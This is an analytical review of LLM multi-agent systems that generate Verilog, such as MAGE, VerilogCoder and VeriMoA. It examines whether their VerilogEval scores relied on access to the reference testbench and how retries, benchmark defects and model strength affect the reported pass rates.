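Zhao and colleagues tested MAGE with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original human-written VerilogEval problems (VerilogEval-Human) and on VerilogEval version 2. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Configuration | VerilogEval-Human | VerilogEval v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single call | 75.0 | 72.4 |
| MAGE's agents merged into one, low temperature | not reported | 83.9 |
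| MAGE, low temperature | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| MAGE, high temperature | 94.8 | 95.7 |

All of these figures are pass rates for the final designs on the benchmark's own reference testbenches. The high-temperature results are averages over 20 runs, and the low-temperature results come from a single run.

The abstract gives MAGE's advantage over Claude alone as 23.3%, and the paper elsewhere calls this a relative improvement. MAGE scored 95.7% and Claude alone scored 72.4%, so the difference is 23.3 percentage points and the relative improvement is about 32%.

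Comparisons between MAGE and earlier systems should account for the underlying model. MAGE scored 94.8% on the human-written problems and VeriAssist scored 50.5%, but Claude alone already scored 75.0%, while VeriAssist's GPT-4 scored 43.5%. A fairer measure is the share of the model's failures that each system removed. That share is 79% for MAGE, 12% for VeriAssist with GPT-4, 42% for AIVRIL2 with Claude, and 81% for CoopetitiveV with GPT-4, if GPT-4's score in the VeriAssist paper is used as CoopetitiveV's baseline. By this measure, MAGE is well ahead of VeriAssist and AIVRIL2 and about level with CoopetitiveV.

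The 83.9% comes from an ablation at low temperature. Zhao and colleagues merged MAGE's agents into one by giving them a shared conversation history. This version scored 11.5 points more than a single call, and separating the histories added another 9.7 points, or about 15 problems. The second gain is larger than chance would usually produce and is the paper's best evidence for dividing the work among agents, but the ablation doesn't show why separate histories helped. They might have made the tests less biased, or they might have kept each prompt short enough for the model to follow.

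High-temperature sampling helped less than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. Raising the temperature from low to high added 2.1 points on v2, or about three problems, and 5.7 points on VerilogEval-Human, or about nine problems. No ablation removes the judge, so its effect on the pass rate is also unknown.

During debugging, the designs' mean score, s(r), rose from 0.669 to 0.890, so the average share of failed checks fell from about a third to about a ninth. MAGE computes this score against its own testbench, and the average excludes problems it had solved before the debug stage. The 0.890 is not the share of correct designs, since a design with a score of 0.89 fails its testbench. The replacement rule also accounts for some of the increase, because it discards any version that scores lower than its parent.

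MAGE's high pass rates suggest that its testbenches were usually right. They are weaker evidence about testbenches written from the specification alone, because the example settings in stable-lab's *MAGE* repository also give the system the reference testbench.

### Changing the model inside MAGE

Zhu and colleagues later ran MAGE with other language models. They mainly wanted to know whether CodeV-R1-7B, a small seven-billion-parameter model they had trained to write Verilog, would be useful in an agent system.

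The table compares each model's pass rate in a single call with its result in MAGE. The single-call figures are for the specification-to-RTL problems of VerilogEval v2. Zhu and colleagues measured all of them except Claude's, which comes from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Single call (%) | In MAGE (%) | Gain (points) | Agents that used the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 64.1 | 76.28 | 12.2 | Not stated |
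| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77.5 (listed only as DeepSeek-R1) | 80.77 | 3.3 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.4 | 88.46 | 26.1 | Not stated |
| CodeV-R1-7B | 68.8 | 94.87 | 26.1 | RTL agent only; Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other roles |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4 | 95.51 | 23.1 | All |

The results in MAGE all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 156, as they would if each VerilogEval problem were answered once. The last two rows differ by one problem, 148 against 149.

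DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest model in a single call and gained the least from MAGE, while DeepSeek-V3 was the weakest and gained 26 points. A model's ability to write Verilog in one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of how well it works in MAGE. Zhu and colleagues observe that MAGE depends strongly on its prompts as well as on the model. Zhao and colleagues developed and tested it with Claude, so their prompts may suit other models less well. Agents also have to return testbenches, verdicts and edits in a format the control program can process, and a model that reasons well about circuits may do this badly.

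The meaning of the first three rows depends on which agents used each model. The label "with Claude" appears only in the CodeV-R1 row, which suggests that GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models filled every role. In that case, their lower scores could come from worse testbenches, judging or debugging as much as from worse designs. But GPT-4o and CodeV-R1-7B are less than five points apart in a single call, so if these models replaced only the RTL agent, the gap of almost 19 points would mean that the choice of model for that agent matters a great deal.

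Zhu and colleagues take the 94.87% as a sign that CodeV-R1-7B is competitive in agent systems. Claude deserves at least as much credit, because in that run it wrote the testbench, judged it and repaired the designs, and the debug agent is free to replace most of what the RTL agent wrote. The experiment needs another run in which a much weaker model writes the first designs and Claude does everything else. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the base model of CodeV-R1-7B, would be a natural choice because it solves only 31.3% of these problems in a single call. If MAGE still scored about 95% with it, the quality of the first designs would hardly matter, whereas a sharp drop would mean that CodeV-R1-7B deserves the credit.

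## Which systems consulted the reference testbench while designing

The published scores, 95.7% for MAGE and 94.2% for VerilogCoder, measure how many final designs passed VerilogEval's reference testbench. The scores alone don't show whether the agents also used that testbench while designing.

In held-out grading, the agents work from the specification, their own tests and ordinary tools such as a compiler, and the evaluator runs the reference testbench only on the finished design. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) state in *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* that their system follows this protocol, using the official testbench only after it has chosen its output. In the other protocol, reference in the loop, the system receives information from the reference testbench or reference design before it gives its final answer.

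Suppose a description asks for a counter with a reset but doesn't say whether the reset is synchronous, and the reference design uses an asynchronous reset. That information can reach the system in four ways.

An agent might read the reference testbench in its prompt and notice that the tests assert the reset between clock edges and check the output immediately. If the file also contains the reference design, as in the first version of VerilogEval, the agent can copy it.

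The reference testbench might instead supply repair feedback. The agent never sees the file, but the simulator reports that the output was wrong just after the reset, so the agent changes the reset logic.

The system might use the reference testbench to choose among candidate designs. For example, it could write two kinds of counter, run both through the testbench and keep the one with fewer mismatches.

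Finally, the system might use the reference testbench as a stopping rule and keep writing counters until one passes. It receives only a pass or a fail for each attempt, but that result determines whether the design is finished, which an engineer without a reference has to judge alone. Stopping at a pass also protects a correct design from further "repairs".

### VerilogCoder: no tests of its own

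*VerilogCoder* (Ho, Ren and Khailany, 2025) describes an NVIDIA system that plans, writes and debugs a circuit but has no agent that writes tests.

1. A planner splits the description into subtasks. A second model compares the plan with the description and asks for changes until the two agree.
2. Another agent extracts three kinds of detail from the description: the signals, the transitions between states, and any examples of behaviour. For one state machine, these include an input *w* that the circuit examines in state B, and the rule that it moves from A to B when *s* is 1.
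3. The system joins the subtasks and details in a graph. Links run from each subtask to the signals it involves, and from each signal to its transitions and examples.
4. A retrieval agent looks up each subtask in the graph, decides how many links to follow, and adds the relevant details to the subtask.
5. The code agent writes Verilog for one subtask at a time, while a second model checks the syntax and compares the code with the subtask. Work on a subtask starts only when the subtasks it depends on are free of errors.
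6. The debug agent simulates the module and edits it until it passes the checks of a "provided testbench".

In an example from Ho and colleagues, a conventional plan for a state machine left out some of the transitions, and the resulting circuit was wrong. With the graph, the model has the transitions when it writes the code.

The debug agent's main tool is a waveform tracer. A simulator log shows which output is wrong and when, but the cause is often in an internal signal. The tracer finds candidate signals using the abstract syntax tree, a representation of the code that links each assigned signal to the expression that sets it. It starts from the wrong output, collects the signals on the right-hand side of its assignment, then the signals that set those, and so on for as many levels as the agent requests.

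For example, if the code sets an output *alarm* to *armed* AND *over_limit*, the tracer lists those two signals one level back. Two levels back, it adds *temperature* and *threshold*, which determine *over_limit*. The agent receives the relevant lines of code and a table of the signals' values over time. It might then see that *over_limit* rises when the temperature equals the threshold, although the specification requires the temperature to be higher. MAGE's checkpoint window would not show *over_limit*.

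Ho and colleagues write that VerilogCoder uses the testbench "only for running Verilog simulator", so the agents don't receive its text. But after each run, the simulator tool tells them the number of mismatches and the time of the first one. For a one-bit output, a mismatch reveals the correct value, since there is only one other possibility. VerilogCoder uses these results to guide repairs and decide when to stop, and the same benchmark testbench determines the final grade.

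With GPT-4 Turbo, VerilogCoder solved 94.2% of the specification-to-RTL problems in VerilogEval version 2. GPT-4 Turbo's best published pass@1 on its own, across several prompt formats and sample sizes, was 60.3%. With Llama 3 70B, VerilogCoder raised the pass rate from 41.7% to 67.3%, so the weaker model still failed about a third of the problems despite testing against the reference. VerilogCoder used about 13 times as many tokens as GPT-4 Turbo alone.

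An ablation compared the graph-based planner with a simpler one, each with and without the tracer. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Planner | Without tracer | With tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 66.7 | 78.2 |
| Graph-based | 74.4 | 94.2 |

Adding the tracer solved 18 more problems with the simple planner and 31 more with the graph-based one, so the two parts work better together than their separate gains would suggest. Ho and colleagues also looked at the problems that at least one of the four versions had failed. The tracer helped more with circuits that the prompt described in words, while the graph-based planner helped more when the prompt contained a table of state transitions or a Karnaugh map (a truth table drawn as a grid), because there the main risk is that the model overlooks an entry.

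All four versions had the simulator and the provided testbench. The simplest one scored only about six points more than GPT-4 Turbo alone, even though its agents could exchange up to 100 consecutive replies. Access to the reference testbench is therefore not enough to reach 94%, since the system also has to use the results well.

The ablation never removes the reference testbench, so it doesn't show how much of the 94.2% depends on it. The tracer in particular starts from a mismatched output, so a wrong expected value would misdirect it, as it would MAGE's debug agent.

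### The undocumented setting behind MAGE's scores

According to Zhao and colleagues' paper, MAGE's testbench agent also receives the reference testbench if one is available. On VerilogEval one always is.

The instructions in a fork, or copy, of MAGE's public code include a sample configuration that sets *use_golden_tb_in_mage* to True. They explain the other eleven options but not this one. The configuration uses the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same temperature, 0.85, as the published experiments. However, it runs a single problem, a NOR gate, once, whereas the published high-temperature scores are averages over 20 runs of the whole benchmark. The sample looks like a quick trial for new users.

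The sample shows that the feature exists and that someone switched it on in the example, but it doesn't prove that the published runs used it. On the project page, Zhao and colleagues repeat the 95.7% without stating the setting. Pan and colleagues mark MAGE as a system with access to the reference, but add that it uses the reference testbench "when available", so it's still unclear whether the published runs used it. Pan and colleagues later ran MAGE without the reference testbench, so the system doesn't require it.

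The setting adds only one file to one prompt, but it could affect every step because MAGE relies on its generated testbench from the first simulation to the last repair. Correct expected values copied from the reference would help throughout. The scores would be strong evidence that a model can write adequate tests from a specification alone if the setting were off, but not if it were on, because the system would then have had help from the benchmark's tests.

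### ChipCraftBrain and ChipAgents

In *CHIPCRAFTBRAIN*, Eryilmaz (2026) describes a commercial system that solved 154 of the 156 VerilogEval problems (98.7%) in the best of seven runs. The seven runs averaged 97.2%. He calls this figure pass@1, but defines it as the share of problems solved within five rounds of refinement.

ChipCraftBrain simulates each draft with whichever testbench it has, whether an existing one, one written by a model, or the VerilogEval reference. Eryilmaz doesn't state outright which one guided the benchmark runs, but his account of a failed problem suggests it was the reference. The circuit, an edge detector, compiled in every round but produced two mismatches each time, and the loop could not remove them. VerilogEval's own testbench reports its results as a mismatch count.

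In the best run, a non-neural solver for Karnaugh maps and truth tables handled six problems. Of the rest, 133 passed in the first round, 12 in the second, and three in the third or fourth. Without refinement, the system would have solved 139 problems, or 89.1%. Refinement added 15 more, or almost ten percentage points.

Benchmark information can also enter a system before a run begins. ChipCraftBrain adds written advice to the specification when it detects certain types of circuit. Eryilmaz developed that advice partly by diagnosing failures on VerilogEval, and he estimates that the advice adds about four points. He also trained the component that chooses between agents on problems that overlap with the benchmark, and acknowledges that the component's benefit may come from memorisation.

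A reference testbench held out for grading can still influence a system's design. Pan and colleagues' system accepts a first draft without testing if a scoring model rates it at 0.80 or higher. They had compared thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on VerilogEval, using the official tests to see which accepted drafts were correct. The system doesn't use those tests when it runs, but they may have influenced the choice of threshold.

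ChipAgents, a commercial tool from Alpha Design AI, reportedly scored 97.4% on VerilogEval version 2. According to the announcement carried by I-Connect007, a trade news site, it solved 152 of the 156 problems, and 155 of the original human-written set. The announcement attributes the results to simulation and debugging tools, "advanced search algorithms" and repeated refinement. A search needs some way to tell good designs from bad ones, but the announcement doesn't say whether ChipAgents used its own tests or the benchmark's. Eryilmaz notes that the company has published neither its method nor its evaluation protocol and advises caution. The 97.4% could be a held-out result or the result of many attempts against the grader, so it isn't evidence for either kind of system.

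### What the papers state about reference access

Pan and colleagues' comparison of earlier systems has a column headed "Golden Ref. Access". The table below shows that column's entries alongside the description in each system's own paper or announcement. The scores are developer-reported pass@1 on human-written VerilogEval problems.

| System | Who writes the tests used during design | Reference access in the developers' own account | Entry by Pan and colleagues | Reported score (%) |
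|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriAssist | The model, if no valid testbench exists | Possible, but not stated for the published runs | Yes | 50.5 with GPT-4 |
| AIVRIL | Code Agent | None described | No | 67.3 |
| AIVRIL2 | Code Agent | None described | Not listed | 77.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| CoopetitiveV | AutoBench, then revised by an agent | None described | Not listed | 94.9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
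| VerilogCoder | The benchmark's developers | Repair feedback and stopping rule | Yes | 94.2 on v2 |
| MAGE | Testbench agent | Text in the prompt, if available | Yes, "when available" | 95.7 on v2 |
| ChipCraftBrain | Varies | Listed as one possible testbench | Not listed | 97.2 on average, 98.7 at best |
| ChipAgents | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not listed | 97.4 on v2 |

"None described" is weaker than a statement that the developers withheld the reference. The AIVRIL and CoopetitiveV papers describe loops built on generated tests, and the most natural reading is that the benchmark's testbench came in only at the end. (For AIVRIL, Pan and colleagues list a score of 64.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 67.3%.)

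The clearest disagreement is over whether VeriAssist consulted the reference testbench. Pan and colleagues enter an unqualified "Yes", but Huang and colleagues describe their system as writing a testbench only when it has no valid one. Their audit of 29 generated testbenches suggests that at least some runs on RTLLM relied on generated tests, since the system would have had no reason to write its own if it had been using the ones RTLLM supplies. The audit doesn't cover VerilogEval.

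VeriAssist could have consulted the reference testbench while designing, despite its modest gain. GPT-4 improved by seven points on the human-written problems with VeriAssist, while the simplest version of VerilogCoder, which had the reference, improved by about six. The published evidence supports calling VeriAssist's use of the reference "optional", as Pan and colleagues do for MAGE.

Their table also covers three systems that search through many designs. They report that COEVO compares each candidate's outputs with those of the benchmark's reference design and uses the result to rank candidates and guide repairs. COEVO scored 97.5% on VerilogEval version 2 with GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 66.8% alone. It produces ten new designs per generation for up to ten generations, so it can compare about a hundred designs with the reference before submitting one.

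Pan and colleagues also mark REvolution "Yes" for access to the reference testbench. It scored 95.5% and runs for up to twenty generations of the same size. EvolVE scored 94.2%, and they mark its access as unspecified. One EvolVE configuration takes expected outputs from an executable reference model, but the score comes from a different one.

Except for CoopetitiveV and Pan and colleagues' own system, every system in these comparisons with a reported result above 90% either had access to the reference testbench or could have had it, or it is unclear whether it did.

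### What retries against the grader are worth

A system that can run the reference testbench while designing can raise its score using only the pass/fail result, because it can keep writing new designs until one passes. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all problems.

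Consider a model with a pass@1 of 60%. The effect of three attempts depends on how its successes are spread over the problems.

| Chance of success per attempt | Score with one attempt (%) | Score with three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every problem | 60 | 1 − 0.4^3 = 93.6 |
| 90% on half the problems, 30% on the other half | 60 | 82.8 |
| 100% on 60% of the problems, 0% on the rest | 60 | 60 |

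In the top row, three attempts without a planner, tracer or repair are enough to match VerilogCoder's score. In the bottom row, retries add nothing because the model gets a given circuit right either every time or never.

Real models are closer to the bottom row. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem from several models and calculated pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 for the specification-to-RTL problems. Pass@10 is the score a system would get if it wrote ten drafts and used the reference testbench to pick one that passed. For comparison, the last column repeats the group's scores for these models inside MAGE.

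| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@5 (%) | Pass@10 (%) | In MAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 | 73.7 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.4 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 88.5 |

GPT-4o reached 73.7% with five attempts. It would have reached 99.4% if it had the same chance of solving every problem. Ten attempts raised the three models' scores by 10 to 13 points.

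That is much less than VerilogCoder's gain of 34 points, so lucky retries are unlikely to explain most of its score. VerilogCoder also made few attempts, averaging 2.37 simulator calls and 1.37 tracer calls per problem, which fits one trace after each failed simulation and a final simulation that passes. Planning and informed repairs must account for most of the gain, although the reference testbench guided those repairs.

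With GPT-4o, the whole MAGE system scored no higher than ten independent drafts would have if filtered with the reference testbench. With DeepSeek-R1, it scored lower than five drafts filtered the same way would have (the MAGE run used a later version of the model). Only DeepSeek-V3 scored much higher in MAGE than repeated sampling could explain.

These figures show why a score obtained with the reference in the loop isn't comparable with single-shot pass@1. In single-shot generation, the model submits one answer without testing it against the reference, and every wrong answer lowers the score. A system that stops when its design passes the reference testbench submits a failing design only after it has run out of attempts. Both submit one answer per problem, so either score can be called pass@1, but the second is closer to pass@k.

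On 302 problems from CVDP, a harder NVIDIA benchmark, ChipCraftBrain scored 94.7% with up to five rounds of error feedback, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 33.56% in single-shot generation. Eryilmaz cautions that the gap in his results measures what the whole process adds to a strong model, and he labels the two protocols as not directly comparable.

Retries can also inflate a score by finding designs that are wrong but pass. Suppose all of a model's drafts for a problem are wrong, but 2% of them pass the tests. A system that submits a single draft would pass 2% of the time, while one that checks 20 independent drafts and keeps any that passes would do so 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, of the time. The evaluator would need a second set of tests that the system had never used to detect this.

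Ho and colleagues compare VerilogCoder only with pass@1 results. A fairer baseline would give a single model the same number of attempts and the same grader. That might be GPT-4 Turbo's pass@3, since VerilogCoder ran the simulator between two and three times per problem on average.

### When the user has a trusted testbench

Consulting a testbench during design can be legitimate. Ho and colleagues modelled VerilogCoder on engineers, who simulate a circuit and revise it until every output matches the expected behaviour. In a company with a separate verification team, a designer may receive tests that the team has already written and checked. An engineer who wants a smaller or faster version of an existing circuit is even better placed, because the old circuit can supply the expected outputs for any input. COEVO suits this situation, since it tries to improve speed, power and area as well as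 correctness. For such users, a score obtained with the reference testbench available during design is useful because it shows how often the system can produce a passing circuit when given reliable tests.

The defence is weaker for a new circuit, which has no finished design to supply the expected outputs. Handwritten tests for a new project may be incomplete or wrong, so even a user with a good testbench should expect a lower success rate than the rate measured against a perfect oracle.

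## What happens to pass rates when the reference testbench is withheld

The system by Pan and colleagues, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 93.1% of the problems in VerilogEval version 2 without access to the reference testbench. MAGE's published score on the same benchmark is 95.7%. The two systems used very different models, so the small gap is not good evidence that withholding the reference has little effect. In a single call, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90.3% of the problems, while MAGE's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 72.4%. Pan and colleagues' system therefore improved on its model's single-call score by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 23.3 for MAGE.

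The gain over the same model's single-shot score is a fairer measure than the final score, which mixes the model's ability with the loop's contribution. Subtracting the single-shot score also removes much of the effect of memorised answers. Both benchmarks have been public for years, and a model trained on the solutions will do well with or without a loop. The comparison is valid only if the model version, problem format and grader are the same in both runs.

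A strong model leaves less room for improvement, so it also helps to compare the share of the model's failures that each system removed. On VerilogEval version 2, Pan and colleagues' system removed 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures (2.8 of 9.7 percentage points), and MAGE removed 84% of Claude's (23.3 of 27.6 points). The systems still differ in many other ways, so the best evidence comes from running the same system with and without the reference testbench, as researchers have done for VeriMoA and MAGE.

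### VeriMoA: replacing the reference with generated tests

*VeriMoA* (Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of agents, in which several agents solve the same problem in parallel and another layer of agents tries to improve their answers. In the standard version, each layer receives only the previous layer's answers, so a good early draft can be lost. VeriMoA keeps every draft in a cache.

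1. Six agents receive the description. Two write Verilog directly, two write a C++ program first and translate it, and two do the same with Python.
2. An evaluator gives each Verilog design a quality score and stores both in the cache.
3. Six agents in the next layer receive the description and the highest-scoring designs so far. The C++ and Python agents also receive the programs that led to the best designs.
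4. After four such layers, a final agent combines the best designs into one answer.

A design that compiles and passes the testbench receives the maximum quality score. One that compiles but fails the testbench receives a base score minus penalties for logic errors, synthesis problems and poor style, which the evaluator looks for in the code itself. A design that does not compile gets partial credit for features such as a proper module structure.

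In the main results, VeriMoA computes this score with the benchmarks' reference testbenches, so it has access to them during generation. In a separate test, Ping and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write both the designs and the testbenches, basing the testbenches on the descriptions, and used the reference testbenches only for the final grade. The table shows both sets of results in percent, with GPT-4o-mini's scores without VeriMoA for comparison.

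| Tests used during design | VerilogEval v2, pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@5 | RTLLM 2.0, pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o-mini alone) | 48.97 | 56.94 | 58.62 | 46.60 | 50.71 | 51.95 |
| Reference testbench | 72.43 | 76.94 | 79.46 | 64.23 | 67.45 | 68.67 |
| Generated testbench | 67.84 | 73.57 | 76.63 | 60.51 | 63.87 | 65.74 |
| Loss from replacement | 4.59 | 3.37 | 2.83 | 3.72 | 3.58 | 2.93 |

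Ping and colleagues describe the loss in pass@1 when generated tests replace the reference testbench as "2.83%-4.59%", but these figures are percentage points. The drop from 72.43% to 67.84%, for example, is 4.59 points, or a relative loss of 6.3%. With generated tests, VeriMoA still gained 18.87 points over GPT-4o-mini alone on VerilogEval, compared with 23.46 points with the reference testbench. On RTLLM, the gains were 13.91 and 17.63 points. VeriMoA therefore kept about four-fifths of its gain in pass@1 on both benchmarks.

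Ping and colleagues attribute this to the testbench's small role. It only marks each design as pass or fail, and the other scoring rules rank the failures. Agents can also use simulator feedback to repair their drafts, but this contributes only about 2%. In MAGE, by contrast, the number of failed checks determines which designs survive, and the expected values guide the repairs.

The scoring rules partly protect against false alarms. If a wrong expected value makes every correct design fail, none of them receives the maximum score, but they can still rank above worse designs and reach the final agent. A false pass is more harmful, because the faulty design receives the maximum score and can serve as an example for every later layer. Ping and colleagues prove that the average score of the selected examples cannot fall from layer to layer, but a higher score from a generated testbench doesn't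 always mean a better design.

The experiment has no version without any testbench, so it doesn't show how much the generated tests contribute. VeriMoA writes up to 24 drafts per problem before the final answer, and the drafts, the code rules and the final agent might produce much of the 18.87-point gain without the tests. The result does show that VeriMoA can work without the reference testbench. Ping and colleagues ran the experiment with only one model, which fails about half the problems on its own.

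### MAGE with the reference hidden

MAGE's pass rates fell much more without the reference testbench. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) ran MAGE with and without the testbench as a baseline for their own system. They used two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and 236 problems from VerilogEval, RTLLM and a newer benchmark, ChipBench.

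They also audited the benchmarks and found 26 problems with defects that affect the grade. In nine, the prompt contradicts the testbench. Another nine have an unreliable testbench, which may reject even the reference design. The other eight have an ambiguous prompt and a testbench that accepts only one interpretation.

The table shows the number of problems solved.

| Method | Flash, sound problems (of 210) | Flash, defective problems (of 26) | Argon, sound problems (of 210) | Argon, defective problems (of 26) |
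|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single call | 198 | 6 | 200 | 11 |
| MAGE, reference hidden | 203 | 7 | 202 | 11 |
| MAGE, reference available | 209 | 19 | 210 | 23 |

Across all 236 problems, MAGE with the reference testbench solved 24 more than Flash alone and 22 more than Argon alone. When the reference was withheld, the gains fell to six and two, so most of MAGE's gain in this experiment depended on it. Without the reference, MAGE still used about ten times as many tokens as Flash alone and more than twenty times as many as Argon alone.

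The defective problems explain much of the difference. With the reference hidden, MAGE passed 18 fewer problems with Flash and 20 fewer with Argon, and defective problems accounted for 12 of the drop in each case. The nine contradictory problems are the clearest example, because a design can pass them only by violating the prompt. MAGE passed six of them with Flash and eight with Argon when the reference was available, but none with Flash and one with Argon when it was hidden. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference design and testbench for one of these, VerilogEval's problem 62, misinterpret the *sel* input described in the prompt. A system that adapts its design to that testbench passes with a circuit that the user did not ask for.

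On the sound problems alone, MAGE solved six fewer designs with Flash and eight fewer with Argon when the reference was hidden. That is a loss of about 3 to 4 percentage points, close to VeriMoA's 4 to 5. But the Gemini models had failed only 12 and 10 of these problems on their own, so this loss removed more than half of MAGE's gain. MAGE still solved five more problems than Flash alone and two more than Argon alone, though the difference of two could easily be chance. On the 42 sound RTLLM problems, MAGE with Argon solved two fewer than Argon alone.

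These runs are also relevant to MAGE's published score of 95.7%. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the reference testbench was available for that result. Li and colleagues describe feedback from the reference testbench as MAGE's default, and Zhu and colleagues also say that MAGE uses reference testbenches for verification. Their descriptions make it more likely that MAGE used the reference testbench to reach the published score, though neither group ran the original experiments.

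Pan and colleagues also ran MAGE without the reference, but to test a rule that returned the first design without simulation if a scoring model rated it highly enough. On VerilogEval version 2, the rule reduced the number of language-model calls by 14.8% and pass@1 by 1.1 points. They report only these changes, not MAGE's pass rate without the reference.

Li and colleagues' runs show that MAGE can work without a reference testbench, though less well, although *ChipMATE* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that existing agent systems such as MAGE and VerilogCoder require one to correct themselves. VerilogCoder would need an added agent that writes tests before anyone could run the same comparison on it, and no published run without its supplied testbench appears to exist.

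### Pan and colleagues: deciding when to test

Pan and colleagues designed their system for users who have only a specification. Writing a testbench requires another model call, and the first design is already correct for most problems. Their system therefore uses Jev, a model built to score an input against a stated question, to decide which designs need testing.

1. A language model writes a design and has up to two chances to fix compilation errors.
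2. Jev reads the specification and the design and returns a score from 0 to 1 for whether the design does what the specification asks. If the score is at least 0.80, the system returns the design without testing it.
3. Otherwise, the language model writes a testbench from the specification, and the system returns the design if it passes.
4. If the design fails, the system makes one repair and writes one new design from the specification alone. For the repair, Jev answers 12 questions about possible faults, such as whether the reset has the wrong polarity. The repair model receives the two most likely categories of fault along with the simulation results.
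5. A third attempt depends on the first design's score. Below 0.50, the system writes another new design. From 0.50 to 0.80, it makes a second repair, but only if every candidate has failed the testbench and none has scored 0.80.
6. The system returns the highest-scoring candidate that passed. If none passed, it returns the highest-scoring candidate overall.

The last rule limits the damage from a false alarm. If a wrong expected value causes every candidate to fail, the system can still choose a correct one by its score. The rule doesn't help if a faulty candidate passes, because the system prefers any candidate that passes to all those that fail.

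The table shows average pass@1 over three runs. The system used the same language model for the designs and the tests.

| Language model | Benchmark | First design (%) | Final design (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | VerilogEval, original human-written set | 78.4 | 83.8 | 5.4 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | VerilogEval v2 | 75.2 | 82.3 | 7.1 | 29% |
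| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | RTLLM 2.0 | 74.0 | 80.7 | 6.7 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | VerilogEval, original human-written set | 90.8 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | VerilogEval v2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 2.8 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | RTLLM 2.0 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 5.4 | 29% |

Pan and colleagues call the first-design scores "single-shot", but these scores include the effect of any repairs made in step 1. The gains therefore exclude syntax fixes, which accounted for most of AIVRIL's improvement.

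To measure how much the self-generated testbench contributes without Jev, Pan and colleagues also ran a simpler system with DeepSeek. It tests every first design and makes up to three repairs against the same testbench. If the testbench gives no usable result, the system writes three new designs and DeepSeek chooses one. The paper reports only the gap between this baseline and the full system, which implies baseline scores of about 81.4% on VerilogEval version 2 and 81.0% on RTLLM, or 6.2 and 7.0 points above the first designs. On these two benchmarks, a plain loop with self-generated tests did about as well as the full system. Jev's main benefit was to lower the cost, with the full system 11.0% to 14.3% cheaper than the baseline across the three benchmarks.

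On the original VerilogEval set, Pan and colleagues report that the full system scored "4.3%" higher than the baseline, which puts the baseline at 79.5% if they mean percentage points and 80.3% if they mean a relative difference. Either way, the self-generated tests added only one or two points. The two VerilogEval sets contain largely the same circuits in different prompt formats, so it is surprising that the gain was several times larger on version 2. Pan and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of the three figures.

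Another experiment supports testing over asking the model to judge its own code. When DeepSeek replaced Jev as the judge on version 2, it accepted 78.8% of first designs without a test, and the final score was 77.6%. The plain baseline, in which DeepSeek tests every design, scored almost four points more. (The two versions also handle failed designs differently, so testing may not account for the whole gap.)

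Jev was more selective. It accepted 56.4% of 312 first designs for the two VerilogEval sets without testing them, and 96.0% of those were correct, so about seven of the 176 accepted designs were wrong. These untested designs therefore caused few of the system's failures, and most came from designs that went through the testbench and repair steps.

### Repair or start again

Pan and colleagues used 56 failed first designs to decide when to repair a design and when to regenerate it. Among the 32 with intermediate scores, repair produced a correct design in 8 cases and regeneration in 4. Among the 24 with low scores, repair succeeded in 6 cases and regeneration in 7.

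These numbers are too small to tell which method is better. If the two methods were equally effective, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would still occur about one time in three. In the low-score group, the methods differ by one design. Both methods failed on most of the designs, so their low success rates matter more than the choice between them.

The results for the whole system weakly support the same conclusion. On VerilogEval version 2 with DeepSeek, the score-based rule reached a pass rate of 82.3%. A fixed rule of two repairs and one new design reached 81.0%, and a fixed rule of one repair and two new designs reached 80.3%. The lead over the better fixed rule is two problems out of 156. Increasing the number of extra candidates from three to six raised the pass rate by only one point, to 83.3%.

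### Stronger models leave less to repair

Yu and colleagues list single-shot scores on VerilogEval version 2 of 64.1% for GPT-4o, 84.7% for GPT-5.5 and 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Pan and colleagues give 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. MAGE added 23 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but no loop can add more than 9.7 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The loop can add fewer points to a strong model's pass rate without being less effective. On VerilogEval version 2, Pan and colleagues' system added 7.1 points to DeepSeek's pass rate and 2.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it removed 29% of the failures in both cases. Across all six combinations of model and benchmark, it removed between 25% and 29% of the failures.

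Benchmark defects further reduce the room for improvement. Li and colleagues report that three of VerilogEval's 156 problems are contradictory, so a system that always follows the prompt can score at most 98.1%. As models improve, these problems make up a growing share of the remaining failures, and systems usually need the reference testbench to solve them.

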